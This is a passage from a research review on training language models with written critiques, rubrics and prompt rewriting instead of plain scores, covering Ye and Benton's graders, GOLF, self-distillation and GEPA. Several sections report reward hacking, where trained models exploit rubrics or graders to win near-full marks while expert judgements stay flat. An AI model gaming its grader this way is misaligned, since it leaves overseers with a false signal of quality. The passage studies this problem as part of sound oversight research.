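| Training on more judgements | 100% | 3 times | 100% | – |

Rubrics helped with stories but not with research plans, where the grader did slightly better with its original prompt. Even for stories, revising the rubric after the first round brought little improvement. The grader gave the model nearly full marks, while the expert's scores stayed flat. The rubric method used about 3,000 expert judgements for stories, but most of them were for choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimisation.

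A correctly applied rubric can still fail if it leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges preferred a trained model's answers to the original model's when they used the rubric, but not when they judged overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded complete answers more than it penalised wordy, inaccurate or irrelevant ones. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) changes the criteria during training so that the model has no fixed target to exploit. Human readers preferred the resulting creative writing 70.5% of the time over the original model's, and the method needed no new human annotations.

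Fresh feedback mattered because a model develops new faults as it trains. Ye and Benton restarted training on stories from the original model, using graders from different rounds. Graders from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first-round grader did not, having seen only the original model's stories.

Ye and Benton tried showing the expert the answers on which the grader's scores varied most, and those on which it disagreed most with the expert. When the feedback went into the grader's prompt, neither method improved the grader more than choosing answers at random.

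### How much of the saving comes from the words

The reductions in the table have two possible causes. One is that a grader can be reused. Each training step for stories used 64 new stories, so 500 steps used 32,000. In the version that needed the fewest expert judgments, the expert judged 1,500 new stories per 500 steps, or about one in 21. That ratio alone is enough to produce a roughly 20-fold reduction, and a grader trained only on scores could in principle be reused just as often.

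The other possible cause is that critiques make a better grader than scores do. To test this, Ye and Benton trained a story grader on the expert's scores alone, with 20,000 judgements at the start and 10,000 more in each round. The model over-optimised against this grader within 200 steps in every round. A grader trained on the same number of full judgements was much more robust and let the model recover the whole gap.

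They also trained a grader on critiques without scores. They showed the weaker model a story with the expert's critique and had it write an assessment and score. After discarding assessments that mentioned the critique, they trained the grader to produce the remaining ones from the story alone. This grader recovered about 80% of the gap, as did one trained the same way on both critiques and scores. Both used 3,000 judgements at the start and 1,500 in each later round, 15% as many as the grader trained on scores.

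This is good evidence that the critiques contained most of what the grader needed. But the grader trained on scores produced a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first, which may have made them harder to exploit. Ye and Benton did not test a grader that writes an assessment but learns only from scores. They also did not find out how many scores would match a given number of critiques, so the saving due to written feedback alone is unknown.

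Another limitation is that the expert was a language model. Its scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, though human experts may also disagree about what makes a story good. Its instructions for judging stories specified a particular taste, including a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophical musings. The same model also evaluated the final results, so the percentages show how well the trained models met its standards, not whether people would enjoy the stories. Ye and Benton tried only two tasks and ran each method once or twice, although runs with identical data could differ considerably.

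### Using critiques to revise answers

A model can also use a critique to write a better answer, which then serves as training data, without anyone training a grader on the critique. An early example, which Ye and Benton cite, is *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote feedback on 100 summaries of Reddit posts. A language model used each piece of feedback to write 20 revisions, and a program picked the revision closest in meaning to the feedback. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on the chosen revisions.

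Evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on revisions to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for the model trained on unrevised summaries. Each figure had a standard error of 5 points, so this comparison alone does not establish that the feedback helped. When evaluators compared the two models directly, they preferred the one trained on revisions 57% of the time.

The result did not replicate when other people wrote the feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) used feedback from hired annotators, which was more varied. A model trained on 100 pieces of this feedback did worse than the model that had written the original summaries. The table shows how often evaluators preferred each method's summaries to new, better human-written ones with 5,000 training examples.

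| Method | Preferred to human summaries |
|---|---|
| Original summarising model | 22.5% |
| Training on human summaries | 28.9% |
| Training on revisions based on feedback | 31.3% |
| Training on revisions, then choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

In the last method, a grader trained on annotators' preferences between pairs of summaries chose the best of 64 summaries. Even without the written feedback, this beat every method that only trained on summaries. Comparisons were therefore more useful here than written feedback, and combining the two worked best. But the model has to write 64 summaries every time somebody wants one.

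*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOLF, a method that brings revisions into reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each prompt. A judge model compares each answer with a good reference answer, gives it a reward of 1 or 0 and writes a critique. The model then reads its failed answers together with the critiques and writes eight revisions. If all the original answers failed, the model would learn nothing from reward alone, so GOLF replaces one of them with a successful revision. GOLF also trains the model to revise answers.

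On three tests of chat and instruction-following, GOLF matched the final score of training on reward alone in 2.1 to 2.3 times fewer steps. However, the revisions double the number of answers per step, so GOLF used only about 10% fewer answers in total.

The improvement in final quality is more convincing. With Llama-3.1-8B, GOLF averaged 49.6 across five scores, compared with 38.8 for reward alone. Reward alone averaged only 41.1 even when the model wrote 16 answers per prompt. Most of the gain depended on the critiques. On the four scores that Huang and colleagues report for this comparison, GOLF averaged 48.8 with critiques and 39.6 without them, while reward alone averaged 36.2. The improvement was smaller for Qwen3-8B, where GOLF beat the best competing method by about two points. GOLF also improved results in mathematics, but there the "critique" included the correct answer, so the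 gain is little evidence of the value of explaining a mistake.

### Learning from feedback that will not be there later

Users want a good answer on the first try, before anyone has written a critique. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* tests two ways to train Llama-3.1-8B to give one, using a much larger model as the critic.

In self-distillation, the model writes a second answer after receiving a critique of its first, then trains to give that second answer on the first try. The method compares the reward for each second answer with the average reward for the first answers. If a quarter of the first answers and all of the second answers are correct, each second answer is 0.75 above that average, and the model learns from all of them. It would learn nothing if the second answers were compared only with one another, because they would all have the same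 reward.

In feedback modelling, the model trains on reward and also learns to predict the critiques, much as Lampinen and colleagues' agents predicted explanations. This lets it learn from failures. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has few successes to learn from, but it can get a critique of every failure.

The table shows results for first answers, without any critique. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for stories, which a language model scored from 1 to 10.

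| Task | Before training | Reward only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves puzzles | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix puzzles | 0.1 | 12.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path puzzles | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 problems | 37.6 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench stories | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Simply showing the model critiques between two rewarded attempts raised accuracy on Binary Matrix to 95.0%, but on other tasks its first answers were about as good as with reward alone.

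The content of the critiques also mattered. When the researchers replaced them with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both tasks they tested. This comes close to directly comparing critiques with right-or-wrong feedback, although it measures the model's final performance rather than how many critiques it needed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a related method with feedback that programs already produce, such as error messages, and reports better sample efficiency than training on scores alone.

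### Rewriting the prompt instead of training the model

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves a model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. It tries a prompt on a few problems, then has a language model read the attempts, scores and any written feedback and propose a better prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on those problems, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of prompts. GEPA usually builds on prompts that did best on at least one problem, so it doesn't get stuck refining a single idea.

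For example, one system answered questions by searching for documents twice. Its original prompt only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's prompt included an instruction to use the second search to look for what the first had missed. If the first document gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the system was to search for the region. A correct-or-incorrect score could not have contained this rule.

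With Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average score on six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9, using 1,839 to 7,051 attempts per task. Reinforcement learning raised it to 48.9, using 24,000 attempts per task. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer attempts, but this figure comes from an instruction-following task where GEPA reached 38.6 after 678 attempts and reinforcement learning scored 35.9, slightly below the untrained model's 36.9. Reinforcement learning did better on AIME competition mathematics, scoring 38.0 to GEPA's 32.0.

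Most of GEPA's attempts tested prompts on the validation set, where it used only the scores. It found its best prompts after between 79 and 737 attempts whose feedback it could learn from. As with Ye and Benton's rubrics, writing the instructions took very little feedback, and most of the effort went into finding out which instructions worked.

GEPA did much worse in Ye and Benton's experiments. With budgets of hundreds to thousands of expert judgements, it recovered none of the gap for Qwen3-8B's stories and 25% for Haiku 4.5's research plans. This is likely because a few sentences can tell a model what to search for, but cannot give a small model the skill to write a good story. Haiku 4.5 may have gained more because it was better at following advice about planning an experiment.

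### When experts cannot read everything

Supervising AI systems becomes harder when they produce work faster than experts can check it. Ye and Benton's method is meant for this situation. An expert reviews a sample of the work while a grader handles the rest, and the expert's later judgements show whether the grader is still reliable.

Providing this feedback may still be too much work for human experts. The version for research plans that needed the least expert work began with 3,000 judgements. If a human expert needed half an hour to read each plan and write a detailed report, these judgements alone would take 1,500 hours. Starting with a much smaller batch may not work, because training the story grader on only a few judgements at first made it agree less with the expert.

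Checking the grader also takes expert time. Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 expert judgements to measure the grader's agreement with the expert reliably. Positive agreement did not guarantee that training would help, and the expert's scores sometimes fell while the grader and the expert still broadly agreed. Over-optimisation was also difficult to reverse, so an expert who checks too rarely may have to restore an earlier version of the model.

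The method assumes that the expert can recognise good work. If a research plan has a flaw that the expert cannot see, the critique will not mention it and the grader will not learn to penalise it. Ye and Benton leave that problem to other methods, such as debate, in which models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge.
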